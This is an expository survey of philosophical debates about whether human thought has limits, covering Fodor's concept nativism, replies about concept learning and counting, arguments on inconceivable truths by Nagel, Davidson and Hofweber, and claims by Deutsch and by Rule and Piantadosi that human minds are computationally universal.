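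If these concepts have no parts, people cannot assemble them from simpler ones and so, by Fodor's 1975 argument, cannot learn them. Fodor concluded that nearly every concept expressed by a single word is innate, including CARBURETOR. In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (2014), Carey puts the number of such words in the *Oxford English Dictionary* alone at over 500,000. Fodor wrote in 1981 that he was not convinced of his conclusion himself. Steven Pinker accepts that some concepts are innate, but far fewer than 50,000. The philosopher Mark Cain defends Fodor's conclusion and argues that Pinker has not shown that the concepts expressed by single words break down into simpler ones.

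Fodor thought that many innate concepts stay latent until an experience triggers them, so his view does not imply that babies think about carburetors. A newly hatched duckling becomes attached to the first moving thing it sees, without weighing evidence that this is its mother. Similarly, seeing a certain kind of object might activate a concept without providing evidence for a hypothesis. A person's biology would determine both which concepts are available and which experiences trigger them.

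The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that evolution would have needed to anticipate all future environments to supply concepts such as CARBURETOR. Chomsky replied that biologists once reasoned the same way about the immune system. They wrongly thought it absurd that the body could already be prepared to make antibodies against artificial substances that had never existed before. This is a good reply to the claim that evolution needs foresight, but the body produces its many antibodies by recombining a limited number of gene segments, which is more like building complex concepts than like having half a million primitive ones. Putnam's objection makes Fodor's conclusion hard to believe, but it does not identify a mistake in the argument.

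### The 2008 argument against learning any concept

In *LOT 2* (2008), Fodor decided that he had never needed the claim about definitions. To learn the concept GREEN OR TRIANGULAR, a person must consider the hypothesis that it applies to things that are green or triangular. That requires thinking of things as green or triangular, and Fodor held that anyone who can do this already has the concept. The person therefore has the concept before any evidence could help them learn it. Fodor had used BACHELOR to make the same point at the 2005 symposium. Anyone who can test the hypothesis that bachelors are unmarried men can already think about unmarried men, and on this definition that is enough to have the concept.

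In 1981 Fodor had allowed a way around this argument. A mind might at first be able to use a complex concept only in hypotheses, and make it available to memory and reasoning once the evidence supported those hypotheses. By 2008 he had given up this proposal and called the idea of concept learning "per se confused".

This version is the most sweeping, but it adds little to the case for limits. Anyone who has GREEN, OR and TRIANGULAR can think of green or triangular things at any time, whether or not we call this learning. Fodor had also stopped inferring that unlearned concepts must be innate. He suggested that people first learn a stereotype, such as a rough statistical summary of what doorknobs look like, and the brain then produces the concept DOORKNOB by a purely neurological process.

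In *Learning Matters* (2011), the philosophers Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence argue that this account is inconsistent. If all learning is hypothesis testing, learning a stereotype is as circular as learning a concept. If people can learn stereotypes in some other way, they might learn concepts that way too. A purely neurological process also leaves it unclear why people in different cultures end up with different concepts. Medieval Europeans explained illness by an imbalance of bodily humours and modern Europeans do not, though both have experienced plenty of illness. No living person has seen purgatory, so people must get that concept by understanding what others tell them about it.

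### From fixed expressive power to unreachable concepts

A mind with fixed primitive concepts and fixed ways of combining them would be closed, in McGinn's sense, to anything it could not represent by combining them. Chomsky made a similar point by observing that no sentence of English is a sentence of Greek. Margolis and Laurence borrow Pinker's comparison with a typewriter that has English letters and so can never type a Tamil character.

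But Fodor's claim about learning does not establish this limit by itself, because people might get new primitive concepts without learning them. Triggering, as he described it in 1981, could not take people past the limit, because biology fixes which concepts can be triggered. The process he proposed in 2008 might take them past it. He compared that process to a landscape in which each learned stereotype rolls towards the nearest valley, and he left open that growth and experience could reshape the landscape.

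The argument also does not show that the innate stock leaves anything out. The 1981 version requires the stock to contain every primitive concept that anyone has ever used or ever will, from WATER to QUARK. However many new concepts scientists come up with, Fodor can say that they were innate all along, so the history of science cannot be used to find where the stock ends. Fodor did expect gaps, but for a separate reason, because he thought that any finite mind must have them.

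### Thinking of a hypothesis for the first time

Two of the replies accept that people learn concepts by testing hypotheses but deny that this is circular. Margolis and Laurence describe a dancer who misses a class and tries to learn a Scottish country dance by watching the others. After several viewings, she has seven of its eight figures in the right order. She watches again and notices the missing figure. She then puts the complete sequence together in her mind for the first time, already certain that it is right. She had all her evidence before she had the full concept, so she did not need the concept to test it.

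Michael Deigan's *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo* (2021) disputes a different part of the argument, Fodor's assumption that anyone who thinks a thought was able to think it. Doing something once by luck does not show that a person has the ability to do it. Someone who happens to draw number 58 from a shaken bag of 10,000 numbered balls did not have the ability to draw that ball. Deigan argues that a learner can likewise hit on a hypothesis by luck, without having had the ability to think it. Many cognitive scientists think that people cannot go through all possible hypotheses and instead generate a few partly at random, keeping those that do well.

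Deigan's example comes from a computer model of how children learn about magnets, by Tomer Ullman, Noah Goodman and Joshua Tenenbaum (2012). A child divides objects into magnets, which attract one another, and everything else. Then the child sees that a magnet attracts paper clips, although the clips do not attract each other. A random change to the child's theory introduces a third class, objects that magnets attract but that do not attract one another. The new theory fits the observations better, so the child keeps it and can now think about magnetic objects at will. On Deigan's view, the thought first occurred to the child by luck, but the child acquired the ability to think it at will by testing the hypothesis.

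Both replies answer the 2008 argument well, but they leave the 1975 limit in place. The dancer already knew every figure. The child's random changes follow a fixed set of rules for building theories, including rules for introducing new terms, so the child can never arrive at a theory that those rules cannot produce. Ullman and colleagues admit that, in one sense, their learner has access to all the necessary concepts from the start. Deigan thinks they concede too much, because someone who can produce any legal sequence of chess moves does not already have every sequence in mind. He is right that the sequences are not stored anywhere, but the rules of chess still determine which sequences are possible.

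### New primitives without hypotheses

Fodor's other critics deny that learning has to involve hypotheses. Nobody memorises a telephone number by guessing numbers and testing them. Carey, a developmental psychologist, gives the example of the indigo bunting, a bird that migrates by the stars. The young bird watches the night sky turn, and a mechanism in its brain finds the centre of rotation and stores the pattern of stars around it. When researchers made the sky in a planetarium turn around a different point, the birds later used that point as north. The bird did not choose among hypotheses about north or build its answer out of simpler concepts. *The end of radical concept nativism* replies that the bird may not have a concept at all, or may only be filling in a detail of one it was born with.

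A better example for human thought is how people acquire concepts of natural kinds, such as ZEBRA. Margolis and Laurence start from Fodor's own theory of what gives a concept its meaning. Roughly, ZEBRA is about zebras because zebras reliably cause people to think it. A horse in bad light may cause it too, but only because zebras do. To acquire the concept, a child needs something that ties a mental symbol to zebras. When the child sees a zebra, they form a new symbol and store the animal's shape and stripes with it. The child also assumes that such animals share some hidden nature that explains how they look, so they will stop calling an animal a zebra if they learn that it is a painted horse. The child has not defined ZEBRA or tested any hypothesis about its meaning, and the symbol has no simpler concepts as parts. Margolis and Laurence conclude that people can learn new primitive concepts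 and increase their expressive power.

Fodor answered that the child learns a theory about zebras and merely acquires the concept as a result. The ancient Greeks could think about stars even though some of them believed that stars were holes in the sky, so having a concept may depend little on the truth of the theory that came with it. Margolis and Laurence reply that unusual cases like this do not show that concepts aren't learned in ordinary cases. The dispute hardly matters for the question of human limits, because if the child ends up with a primitive concept that was not available before, the child's expressive power has increased, whatever we call the process.

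Daniel Weiskopf defends a similar position in *The Origins of Concepts* (2008). He describes several ways a mind could generate new primitive concepts and argues that they count as learning because the learner has good reasons to use them. Like Margolis and Laurence, he denies that learning must be hypothesis testing. Carey cites him for the point that any new primitive, even one as ordinary as DOG, increases expressive power if no combination of earlier concepts means the same.

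If these replies are right, people are not limited to a fixed list of concepts. They can form a concept of any animal they come across, including one that did not exist when the human brain evolved, which also answers Putnam's worry. But the child in the example relies on an innate template, roughly "the same kind of thing as that", and has to encounter a zebra or at least learn about one. A concept that fits none of the innate templates might still be out of reach. Laurence and Margolis reject Fodor's view, but in *The Building Blocks of Thought* (2024) they argue that people are born with many concepts and many specialised ways of learning others.

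### How children learn to count

According to Carey (2011), in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, babies start with some concepts as well as sensory representations, and their conceptual systems later change in kind. In her 2014 paper, she argues that this happens when children learn to count. This is her main example, and it does not depend on an innate template made for the purpose.

Babies can keep track of up to three individual objects. They can also compare larger collections approximately, but this sense of quantity cannot tell ten from eleven. Toddlers learn from grammar to distinguish one thing from several. None of these three systems can express *exactly seven*. Carey calls the process that gets children there "Quinean bootstrapping", after the philosopher W. V. Quine, and describes it in these steps:

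1. Soon after turning two, a child learns to recite "one, two, three, four" while pointing at things. The words mean no more to the child than "a, b, c, d" would.
2. Separately, the child learns what "one" means by storing a mental model of a single object and using the word for any collection that matches it one for one. "Two" follows seven to nine months later, and then "three" and "four".
3. The child notices that counting three things ends on "three", which is also the word for a collection of that size.
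4. The child lines up the two orders, so that moving to the next word in the list corresponds to adding one more object.
5. The child concludes that every word in the list stands for one more than the word before it. "Seven" now means exactly seven.

Children take a year and a half to two years to get from reciting the list of number words to understanding it. Until then, they fail a range of tasks with the number words they have not yet worked out, such as handing over the right number of objects. Once they pass one of these tasks, they pass the others too, which suggests they have understood something general. Carey thinks "seven" gets its meaning partly from its place in the list, which children first learn without knowing what the words mean. She denies that they define "seven" in terms of earlier concepts.

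Georges Rey (2014), in *Innate and Learned*, replies that children can only use an analogy they understand. To line up the words with the collections, a child must already be able to think of one collection as having one more object than another. He also asks why the child generalises correctly, since a child who has learned the words up to ten has seen nothing to rule out that the meanings start again from one after that. Rey distinguishes the concepts a person possesses from those that are manifest, meaning ready for use in thought. In his view, bootstrapping makes more concepts manifest and so increases what a child can actually think, but it does not increase what the child's system of representation could in principle express.

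Carey answers that if possessing a concept just means having the potential to use it one day, then everyone possesses every concept they will ever use. Nobody denies that, so the debate must be about something else. She is right that the word "possess" adds nothing here. But Rey's point about expressive power still holds if we restate it in terms of what infants can already use. The question is then whether some combination of their innate concepts and innate logic is already enough to define the numbers.

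A computer model by Steven Piantadosi and colleagues (2012) shows that a rule for counting could be learned by combining concepts the learner already has. The model starts with concepts for collections of one to four things, the list of counting words and a powerful logic. It considers over 11,000 combinations of these and finds a rule that works up to ten. To count a collection, the rule removes things one at a time until one is left, and moves one word up the list for each thing removed. As it learns, the model goes through stages much like a child's. Carey doubts that real children learn this way, because nobody has shown that they have such a logic and such a large search seems unrealistic.

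She also points to Alex, a grey parrot that Irene Pepperberg trained for thirty years. Alex knew the words for collections of one to six. Pepperberg then taught him to name the written numerals 7 and 8, and to pick the bigger or smaller of two numerals, but never showed him which quantities 7 and 8 stood for. The first time she asked him to label a collection of seven things, he gave the right word. He could not have tested hypotheses about the word against examples, because he had never seen it paired with a collection. This is good evidence against Fodor's claim about how learning works, but it does not show that Alex's mind became able to express something it could not express before.

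Carey concedes that she would back away from her claim about expressive power if infants' innate resources turned out to be enough to express arithmetic. In 2014 researchers had hardly studied what logic infants start with, so her example does not yet show that expressive power can increase. But if Rey is right, that would be poor support for severe limits, because a mind whose only obvious number skills were tracking three objects and estimating larger groups would have been able, in principle, to express arithmetic all along. *The end of radical concept nativism* goes further and argues that people probably have no expressive power left to gain.

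## Whether every mind has truths it cannot conceive

Fodor also had a reason to expect limits on human thought that does not depend on his claim that nobody learns new concepts. In the closing part of *Modularity of Mind*, he argued that any mind is likely to be epistemically bounded. A mind needs some structure of its own to think at all, and he could not see how it could have that structure without limits on what it can think. Some philosophers reply that people cannot make sense of the idea of a truth that no human could conceive.

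### Why a general intelligence can still be bounded

A module, in Fodor's sense, is a special-purpose part of the mind that works automatically and without access to most of the information in the rest of the mind. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, and the lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. Fodor thought that modules handle perception and language, and that more general systems form beliefs. Evolutionary psychologists have since argued that more of the mind is modular than he thought.

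A mind made only of modules would probably be bounded, because it would need great luck to have a module for every subject. Fodor argued that a general intelligence is no safer, even though it can turn to any subject. His example was about the simplest inquirer there could be, with a source of hypotheses, a body of data, and a measure of how well the data confirm each hypothesis. Nothing about it is specialised, but each of its parts can fail.

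Suppose such an inquirer is studying gravity and Einstein's theory is true. If its source of hypotheses supplies only theories in which space is flat, it will never consider Einstein's. If it does consider Einstein's theory, its data may be too coarse to support it. Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) further each century than Newton's theory predicts, and an inquirer that could not measure so small an angle would miss this evidence. Even with both theories and good measurements, it might value simplicity so highly that it kept Newton's theory and blamed the discrepancy on an unseen planet, like the one astronomers looked for in the nineteenth century.

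In the last two cases, Fodor's inquirer can think of the truth but never comes to believe it, so only the first of the three is closure in McGinn's sense. To be sure of avoiding all three failures, the inquirer would need parts that worked well in any universe it might be in. Having no preferences among hypotheses would not meet this requirement, because the inquirer would then be unable to generalise from its data.

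Giving a mind as little structure as possible would not remove its limits. Hume's model of the mind, which McGinn used to illustrate closure, does little more than copy sense impressions and link the copies together. Fodor argues that such a mind, despite having almost no built-in structure, could not develop a science of electrons. Its lack of structure is part of the reason, and something with even less structure, such as a brick, has no beliefs at all.

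Fodor also compared people with spiders. There are clearly things spiders cannot think about, and it would be surprising if one species had no such limits. This comparison is weaker than the argument about the inquirer, because spiders do not form scientific hypotheses, so their limits may come from lacking something that people have. But the comparison does put some of the burden of proof on anyone who thinks people are the exception.

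### Truths that are too long and truths of the wrong kind

Any finite brain is too small for some truths. Fodor observed that solving a problem might take just one more neuron than a person has. *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?* (Thomas Hofweber, 2018) gives an extreme example: the exact distance between every two grains of sand on Earth. With about $10^{24}$ grains, there are about $5 \times 10^{47}$ pairs, and reading out one distance a second would take about $10^{30}$ times the present age of the universe. Nobody will ever think this whole truth, but it is not mysterious, since each distance is easy to state.

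Fodor was more interested in limits on which hypotheses are available. More neurons would not help Hume's imaginary mind if it could only use them to store more copies of its impressions.

A mind with unlimited time and memory could still miss some truths. English has a finite alphabet and every English sentence has a finite length, so one could in principle put all the sentences in a numbered list, ordered by length and then alphabetically. In the nineteenth century Georg Cantor proved that no such list can include every real number. For each real number there is the fact that it is a real number, so there are more facts than sentences. People can use one sentence to state different facts in different contexts, as with "I'll have another one of those", but Hofweber doubts that this helps much with real numbers.

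This argument is the closest thing to a proof on the subject, and it applies to any mind that thinks in finite combinations of a finite stock of symbols. But the facts it concerns are uninteresting, because they all have the same form, which people already understand, and people lack only a name for each number.

Hofweber thinks a more serious limit would come from missing forms of thought. "The sky is blue" describes a thing as having a property. "The sky is blue because air scatters blue light" has a different form, since "because" joins two whole sentences. A mind limited to the simpler form might think about sky, air and light without being able to represent this explanation. Human thought includes "because", but it may lack other forms that some facts require. Hofweber suggests a test for limits of this kind. If a truth is beyond us, even an alien who understood it and spoke perfect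 English could not communicate it to us.

### Borrowing concepts from experts and instruments

One objection to Fodor is that people do not have to rely on their own minds to get concepts. Hilary Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he meant by it whatever botanists mean. Instruments can play the same role. In Fodor's own theory, concepts get their meaning from what causes them, and a botanist or a Geiger counter can be a link between the cause and the thought. If people can connect their thoughts to any property in this way, the inner makeup of the mind does not rule out any concept, and Fodor has no reason to think that people are bounded.

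This objection works better for instruments than for experts. People can defer to botanists about elms because botanists can recognise them. If a concept were beyond every human, there would be no human expert to defer to. But an instrument can respond to something that nobody understands. Wilhelm Röntgen named X-rays in 1895, using "X" for an unknown quantity, and physicists could think and argue about them for years before establishing that they were electromagnetic waves.

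But people can refer to something without having a theory of it. The name "X-rays" did not provide the hypothesis that they were waves. Hofweber discusses a similar worry about aliens who lend us their vocabulary. If they told us that some object was "wallereanesfsa", we might be able to repeat this truth without understanding it. If they gave us a name for an entire theory, we could even say that the theory was true. Hofweber finds this too shallow a way to rule out inexpressible truths. Deference may remove the limits on what people can refer to, but Fodor's inquirer can still lack the hypotheses it needs.

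### Davidson's argument from translation

The American philosopher Donald Davidson, in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), attacked the view that different people or cultures might organise the world by such different concepts that what is true for one is not true for another. If his argument is right, it also undermines the idea of inconceivable truths, because no alien could speak a language full of truths that we could never translate.

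Davidson treats a conceptual scheme as a set of languages that people can translate into one another, so English and French belong to the same scheme. A completely different scheme would be a language whose sentences were mostly true but that nobody could translate into ours. He argues that we do not know what "true" would mean in this description. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who held that a satisfactory theory of truth for German must imply statements like this one for every German sentence:

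"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

The words after "if and only if" translate the German sentence into the language of the theory. Davidson thinks this is our best account of truth and concludes that we have no understanding of truth in a language apart from translation.

He also asks how we could tell that aliens were speaking at all. An interpreter has to work out what speakers mean and what they believe at the same time. Suppose a friend watches a ketch sail past and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but the smaller mast stands in a different place. The friend may have misjudged its position, or may call ketches "yawls." If the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, a difference in vocabulary is more likely. Interpreters can make such judgements only by assuming that speakers are right about most things. Davidson thinks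 that if we could not make sense of a creature's noises in this way, we would have no reason to call them speech.

An intermediary would not help. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and a Saturnian tells us she is translating Plutonian, which we cannot translate at all. Davidson replies that we would start to wonder whether we had understood her correctly.

### Nagel's nine-year-olds

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel took Davidson to be a kind of idealist, who believes that whatever exists must be something people could conceive of. In Nagel's reconstruction, the idealist argues that we can talk about the inconceivable only by using very general ideas, such as existence and truth. The idealist then claims that these general ideas cannot extend beyond our specific ideas of the kinds of things that can exist or be true.

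Nagel's answer begins with people who have a permanent mental age of nine. They cannot come to understand Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity, magnetism and light, or Gödel's theorem in logic. He then imagines a whole species like this, with a language that we could translate into part of ours. We would know truths that they could not conceive of. If we did not exist in that world, light would still behave as Maxwell's equations describe, although nobody could understand the equations.

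One member of this species, whom Nagel calls "Realist junior", wonders whether some things about the world are beyond the understanding of everyone like him. Some things are, and it would be wrong to tell him he was talking nonsense. Nagel thinks we may be in the same position. Beings far more intelligent than us could list truths we cannot conceive of, and those truths would still be true if the beings did not exist.

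Terence Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, finds this unconvincing. Nagel never says why his opponents think that general ideas cover no more than specific ones do. Edward thinks Nagel only explains why it is natural to disagree with them, as if someone argued against determinism by explaining why people believe in free will.

Edward is right about the omission, but the example does more than explain an intuition. We can name some of the truths that Realist junior cannot conceive of, so we know that his general idea of a truth covers more than his specific ideas do. Anyone who thinks that our general idea cannot also cover more than our specific ideas has to explain how ordinary adults differ from him.

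The example also weakens Davidson's argument. If the nine-year-olds met us, they could interpret most of what we said about food and the weather. This would give them good reason to regard us as speakers, even if they never managed to translate what we said about Gödel's theorem.

Edward gives his own reason for thinking that Davidson's argument leaves room for inconceivable truths. He describes a child who can play chess and who asks why a player has just resigned. The players explain that the opponent could force checkmate in four moves, and demonstrate it on the board. The child has every concept in the explanation, such as king and move, but cannot follow it. Tests suggest that the child will never be able to follow explanations this complicated.

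Similarly, superior beings might express a truth using only concepts we have, and we might still not understand it. So even if we could translate every truth that anyone could state, it would not follow that we could conceive of them all. Edward therefore denies that Davidson's claim about translation makes him an idealist. But the child's difficulty may come only from the length of the explanation, which would make it closer to Fodor's missing neuron than to a missing concept.

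### Hofweber's argument from the word "everything"

Hofweber defends a conclusion much like the one Nagel attacked, but for a very different reason. He first makes a case for the opposite view, using an argument from evolution much like Pinker's and an analogy. A honeybee cannot represent the fact that Greece has an economic crisis, and other beings might be as far above us as we are above the bee. If what exists matched exactly what people can represent, that would need an explanation, and none is obvious. On the usual view of facts, Hofweber says, the "smart money" is on there being some that people cannot represent.

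He then uses ordinary language to argue against the usual view of facts as a collection of things that exist whether or not anyone represents them. When we say that Sharon believes that grass is green, Hofweber denies that the clause "that grass is green" names a proposition to which Sharon is related, or names anything else. It still follows that Sharon believes something, but the word "something" does not always stand for a thing. For example, his daughter wants a unicorn, so she wants something, although there are no unicorns.

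In Hofweber's account, "Sharon believes something" is short for an infinitely long statement: Sharon believes that grass is green, or Sharon believes that snow is white, and so on, with one entry for every sentence of our language. "There is a fact that people cannot represent" works in the same way. In symbols, with $p$ standing for each sentence of English in turn, it means

$$\bigvee_p\,(\text{people cannot represent that } p).$$

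The list begins "people cannot represent that grass is green, or people cannot represent that snow is white". Every entry is false, because anyone who understands an English sentence can represent what it expresses. The whole statement is therefore false, and people can represent every fact. Hofweber accepts that aliens might have much better spaceships than ours but denies that they could represent any facts we cannot.

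The conclusion is a form of idealism, although Hofweber does not think that minds create electrons. He holds that which things exist does not depend on us, but the range of possible facts about them depends on the human mind. In a companion essay, Hofweber (2018) admits that it should seem "somewhat absurd" for human minds to be central to reality. He developed the position in his book *Idealism and the Harmony of Thought and Reality* (2023), where he adds that people have some "inescapable" concepts that they could not rationally replace. Matti Eklund (2025), in a review with the same title, calls the book impressive and original, and notes that its defence of idealism rests mainly on the argument about language.

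Robert Trueman (2020), in *Idealism and the Identity Theory of Truth*, agrees with Hofweber that clauses such as "that grass is green" do not name anything, but he thinks there is a better way to understand general statements about facts. He reads the disputed statement as

$$\exists p\,(\text{people cannot represent that } p),$$

or, in words, "there is a way for the world to be that people cannot represent". The symbol $\exists$ means "there is", and here it generalises over ways for the world to be, including any that English has no sentence for. The statement might still be false, but the meaning of "there is" no longer guarantees that it is.

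Trueman supports his reading with a simpler claim, that some facts cannot be stated in present-day English. This is very probably true, since the languages of a thousand years ago could not express quantum mechanics, and English may well look just as limited a thousand years from now. But if "some facts" covers only what sentences of present-day English can state, the claim is automatically false. Hofweber's full account also allows for sentences about objects that English has no names for. This would account for facts about a newly discovered planet, but a language without the concept of superposition seems to lack more than a name for an object.

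Nagel's nine-year-olds pose a further difficulty for Hofweber's argument. They could use it in their own language, with a list containing only their own sentences, and conclude that they could represent every fact. We would know that they were missing Gödel's theorem. Hofweber denies that he is cheating like someone who claims to own everything and then explains that by "everything" he means his own possessions. He says that he leaves nothing out because there is no wider collection of facts, but the nine-year-olds could say the same. Hofweber regards the choice between accounts of sentences about "every fact" as a largely empirical question about language, and Trueman's account fits both the history of science and Nagel's example better.

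### The charge of verificationism

Verificationism is the doctrine that a claim has meaning only if some possible evidence could count for or against it. Fodor charged that arguments against the possibility of inconceivable truths rest on this doctrine or something close to it. If truth depended on what people could find out, no truth could be beyond them. Fodor thought instead that the world is the way it is whether or not anyone can discover it.

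The charge fits Peirce well. In 1878 he defined truth as the opinion on which all investigators are fated to agree in the end, so a truth that investigators could never reach would be a contradiction. Chomsky took his idea of a limited set of hypotheses from Peirce, but he does not need Peirce's definition of truth.

The charge is partly right about Davidson. He asks what evidence could show that aliens speak a language we cannot translate, finds none, and concludes that the idea makes no sense. That follows only if a claim is meaningless when no evidence could support it. Davidson could answer that a language is by definition something others can interpret. Aliens whose thinking we could not interpret would then have no language in his sense, but they might still understand the world much better than we do.

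Davidson's argument from Tarski concerns what people mean by "true", so it does not depend on evidence. But Tarski's theory is about sentences. If nobody has ever put a fact into words, there is no sentence to translate, so the argument leaves open the possibility that people cannot conceive of that fact.

Hofweber is not a verificationist. He separates facts people cannot represent from facts they cannot know, and he does not mention evidence in his argument. If the argument fails, it is because he is wrong about the meaning of words such as "everything".

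### Whether the missing truths matter

None of these replies shows that inconceivable truths are impossible. Fodor's conclusion is probably correct, because a finite inquirer would need extraordinary luck for its hypotheses to include every truth. Vlerick calls Fodor, McGinn and Chomsky "epistemic pessimists", but this conclusion alone is not very pessimistic, because it does not identify any truth that people are missing, and the missing ones might be no more interesting than facts about unnamed numbers.

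People do not seem to run into inconceivable facts in everyday life or in science. When they ask what caused something, they can usually at least state the possible answers. Hofweber offers an explanation that would apply if he were wrong about language. Imagine a mind that knows only whole numbers and can add, subtract and multiply them. Its calculations produce only whole numbers, so it never comes across one half, although there are infinitely many fractions between any two whole numbers. In the same way, the causes and explanations of things people can think about might always be other things they can think about. The rest of reality, however large, would then make no difference to ordinary questions.

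Truths that a mind cannot conceive could still affect whether its very general conclusions are correct. The imaginary mind would get all its sums right but would wrongly conclude that every number is whole. Hofweber thinks people could make the same mistake in concluding that everything is physical, since everything they can think about might be physical even if some of reality is not. He recommends holding such claims modestly rather than giving them up. Showing that people cannot conceive the answer to a particular question, such as how the brain produces consciousness, would require an argument about that question.

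## Whether a universal computer could grasp any theory

Fodor expected every finite mind to have limits because it needs a structure of its own, but computers look like a counterexample. In the 1930s mathematicians discovered that a single machine with a fixed, very simple structure can carry out any computation that any other machine can, given enough time and memory. The physicist David Deutsch and the psychologists Joshua Rule and Steven Piantadosi argue that human minds are universal in this sense. If they are right, no other kind of mind could have thoughts that are in principle beyond people.

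### One machine that can imitate every other

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1936), in *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, wanted to say exactly what a person can calculate by following rules. He compared the person to a machine that works on a paper tape divided into squares. The machine scans one square at a time and has a limited number of internal states, much as a person can keep only so much in mind. For each combination of state and symbol, a rule determines what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. For example, a machine with these two rules prints 010101 and so on forever:

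- In state A, on a blank square, write 0, move right and change to state B.
- In state B, on a blank square, write 1, move right and change to state A.

Turing then described one machine that can imitate all the others. Its tape starts with another machine's rules, written in code. To imitate the machine above, it records the current state as A, looks up the rule for A, writes 0, changes the recorded state to B, and looks up the rule for B. Its own rules never change, but with a different set of rules on its tape it could add numbers or play chess. A system that can do this is Turing-universal. Ordinary computers are Turing-universal too, except that their memory is limited.

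Universal systems can be simple. One, Rule 110, is a row of black and white squares that all update together. At each step, a black square turns white if both its neighbours are black, a white square turns black if the square on its right is black, and the others stay as they are. With the right starting row, the system can carry out any computation.

Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which implies that if any step-by-step method can solve a problem, a Turing machine can too. Adding to a universal machine would then never expand what it can compute. By contrast, a child whose logic has only "and", "or" and "not" can express more by adding "all". But universality requires unlimited tape and time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* points out that some computable functions may need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the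 universe.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replied in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), in a passage quoted at the start of the online discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*. He argues that if our brains are only too slow or too small, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. He thinks the claim that we lack something no amount of speed or memory could supply amounts to saying that the world is not explicable, which he compares to believing in the supernatural. He concludes that people are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that anyone can.

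Part of Deutsch's case is about hardware. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he argues that all thinking is computation and that any universal computer can emulate any other. People can therefore think anything an artificial mind can, and technology could remove any differences in speed and memory. In *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he adds that specialised brain tissue would make no difference. His example is a person born without the part of the brain that enables other people to feel love. That part affects the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that computed the same signals and adjusted the same chemicals could replace it. Deutsch thinks the person would then feel love. The same would apply to any special tissue that gave aliens an insight we lack.

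Deutsch also weakens the argument by guessing that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone rewired it neuron by neuron. So apes may have good enough hardware, yet no ape will ever understand quantum theory, because apes lack the right program and cannot write it themselves. People could be in the same position relative to some better program.

His answer, which he offers as a guess, is that the human program is itself universal. He thinks the ability to explain things arrived in a single jump, which humans made and apes did not, so there is no higher level for aliens to occupy. He allows in the book that other levels of universality could exist, but says he knows of no plausible argument for them.

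Patel suggests that creativity might come in limited forms. A cat that has never seen another cat open a door may climb onto a countertop and jump on the handle, as if it had thought of a theory and tested it. Deutsch replies that a sophisticated inborn program explains the cat's behaviour, and that no cat can tell a story. Patel also mentions a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults could not do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip, and asks whether those adults could explain quantum computing. Deutsch says they could if they wanted to learn and first picked up the background. This makes his view hard to test, since he can attribute almost any failure to understand to a lack of interest or background.

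The comparison with the supernatural also does little to support his argument. Quantum theory isn't supernatural just because no chimpanzee can understand it, and the same could be true of a theory that no human can understand.

### Rule and Piantadosi's argument

In *The end of radical concept nativism*, Rule and Piantadosi respond to Fodor's claim that learning cannot increase what a mind is able to express. They agree with the claim, but only because they think people already have all the expressive power there is:

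1. The mind is a computation.
2. Concepts are parts of the mind, so they are computations too.
3. Human minds are Turing-universal, so they can express every possible computation.
4. Human minds can therefore express every possible concept.

This also lets them answer Fodor's claim that concepts such as PAINT are primitive because nobody can define them. A letter on a computer screen has no simpler letters inside it, but the computer still builds it out of bits. Similarly, the mind could build PAINT out of computations too simple to be concepts. People would then fail to define "paint" because they have no words for those computations.

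The third step needs the most support. Rule and Piantadosi point out that Turing based his machine on a person calculating, and that people learn to use universal systems such as programming languages. They claim that nobody could do so without being universal. This claim is too strong. Some universal Turing machines have fewer than two dozen rules. A device that only looked up those rules and marked a tape could run one, but without the tape it would be very limited. When someone works through Rule 110 on squared paper, the universal system is the person together with the paper. Rule and Piantadosi say that they mean more than following rules, and that a mind can create, run and analyse effectively any computation. They may be right, but people's skill with programming languages does not prove it.

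### A mind that can combine only five symbols

Actual people have limited memories, and Rule and Piantadosi think this limit makes real concept learning possible. They imagine a mind that has universal primitives but can combine at most five symbols at once. It cannot directly form a concept that needs six symbols, such as ABCDEF. But it can form ABC and call it P, then form DEF and call it Q. The concept is now PQ, which uses only two symbols.

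Psychologists use the term chunking for giving a group of symbols a single name. Chunking lets a mind with limited memory have thoughts it could not have had before, though it would add nothing to a mind with unlimited memory. The gains grow quickly. If each name stands for five symbols, a mind can combine five names to cover 25 of the original symbols. Names for groups of names raise this to 125, and ten levels in all raise it to $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million. Mathematics students do something similar. Once they know what a prime number is, they can think about whether there are infinitely many primes without going back over division each time.

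Fodor accepted that learning a language could help people in roughly this way, but he did not think limits on memory mattered to his theory. He was asking about a mind with unlimited memory and a restricted set of primitives. Rule and Piantadosi reply that people instead have restricted memories and primitives that can express anything.

Chunking cannot make every long thought manageable, though. The names would not help if reasoning about PQ required holding all six of the original symbols in mind at once. The distances between all the grains of sand on Earth probably have no pattern that a short list of names could capture. A mind also has to think of ABC and DEF before it can discover that they are useful together, and each may be useless alone.

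### Having a concept to some degree

Fodor assumed that a mind either has a concept or does not. Rule and Piantadosi propose a scale instead. Let $T(c)$ be the total number of bits of information needed to specify a concept $c$, and let $R(c)$ be the number of bits that a learner still has to get from outside in order to pick it out. Then

$$\text{degree of possession of } c = T(c) - R(c).$$

They illustrate this with word processors and the text of *The Hobbit*. The book has about 489,000 characters, but English is so predictable that about 587,000 bits are enough to specify the text. Every word processor in the table has a full keyboard and can produce any text. Some also have unlabelled buttons that insert parts of the book, and the user has to press these buttons in the right order.

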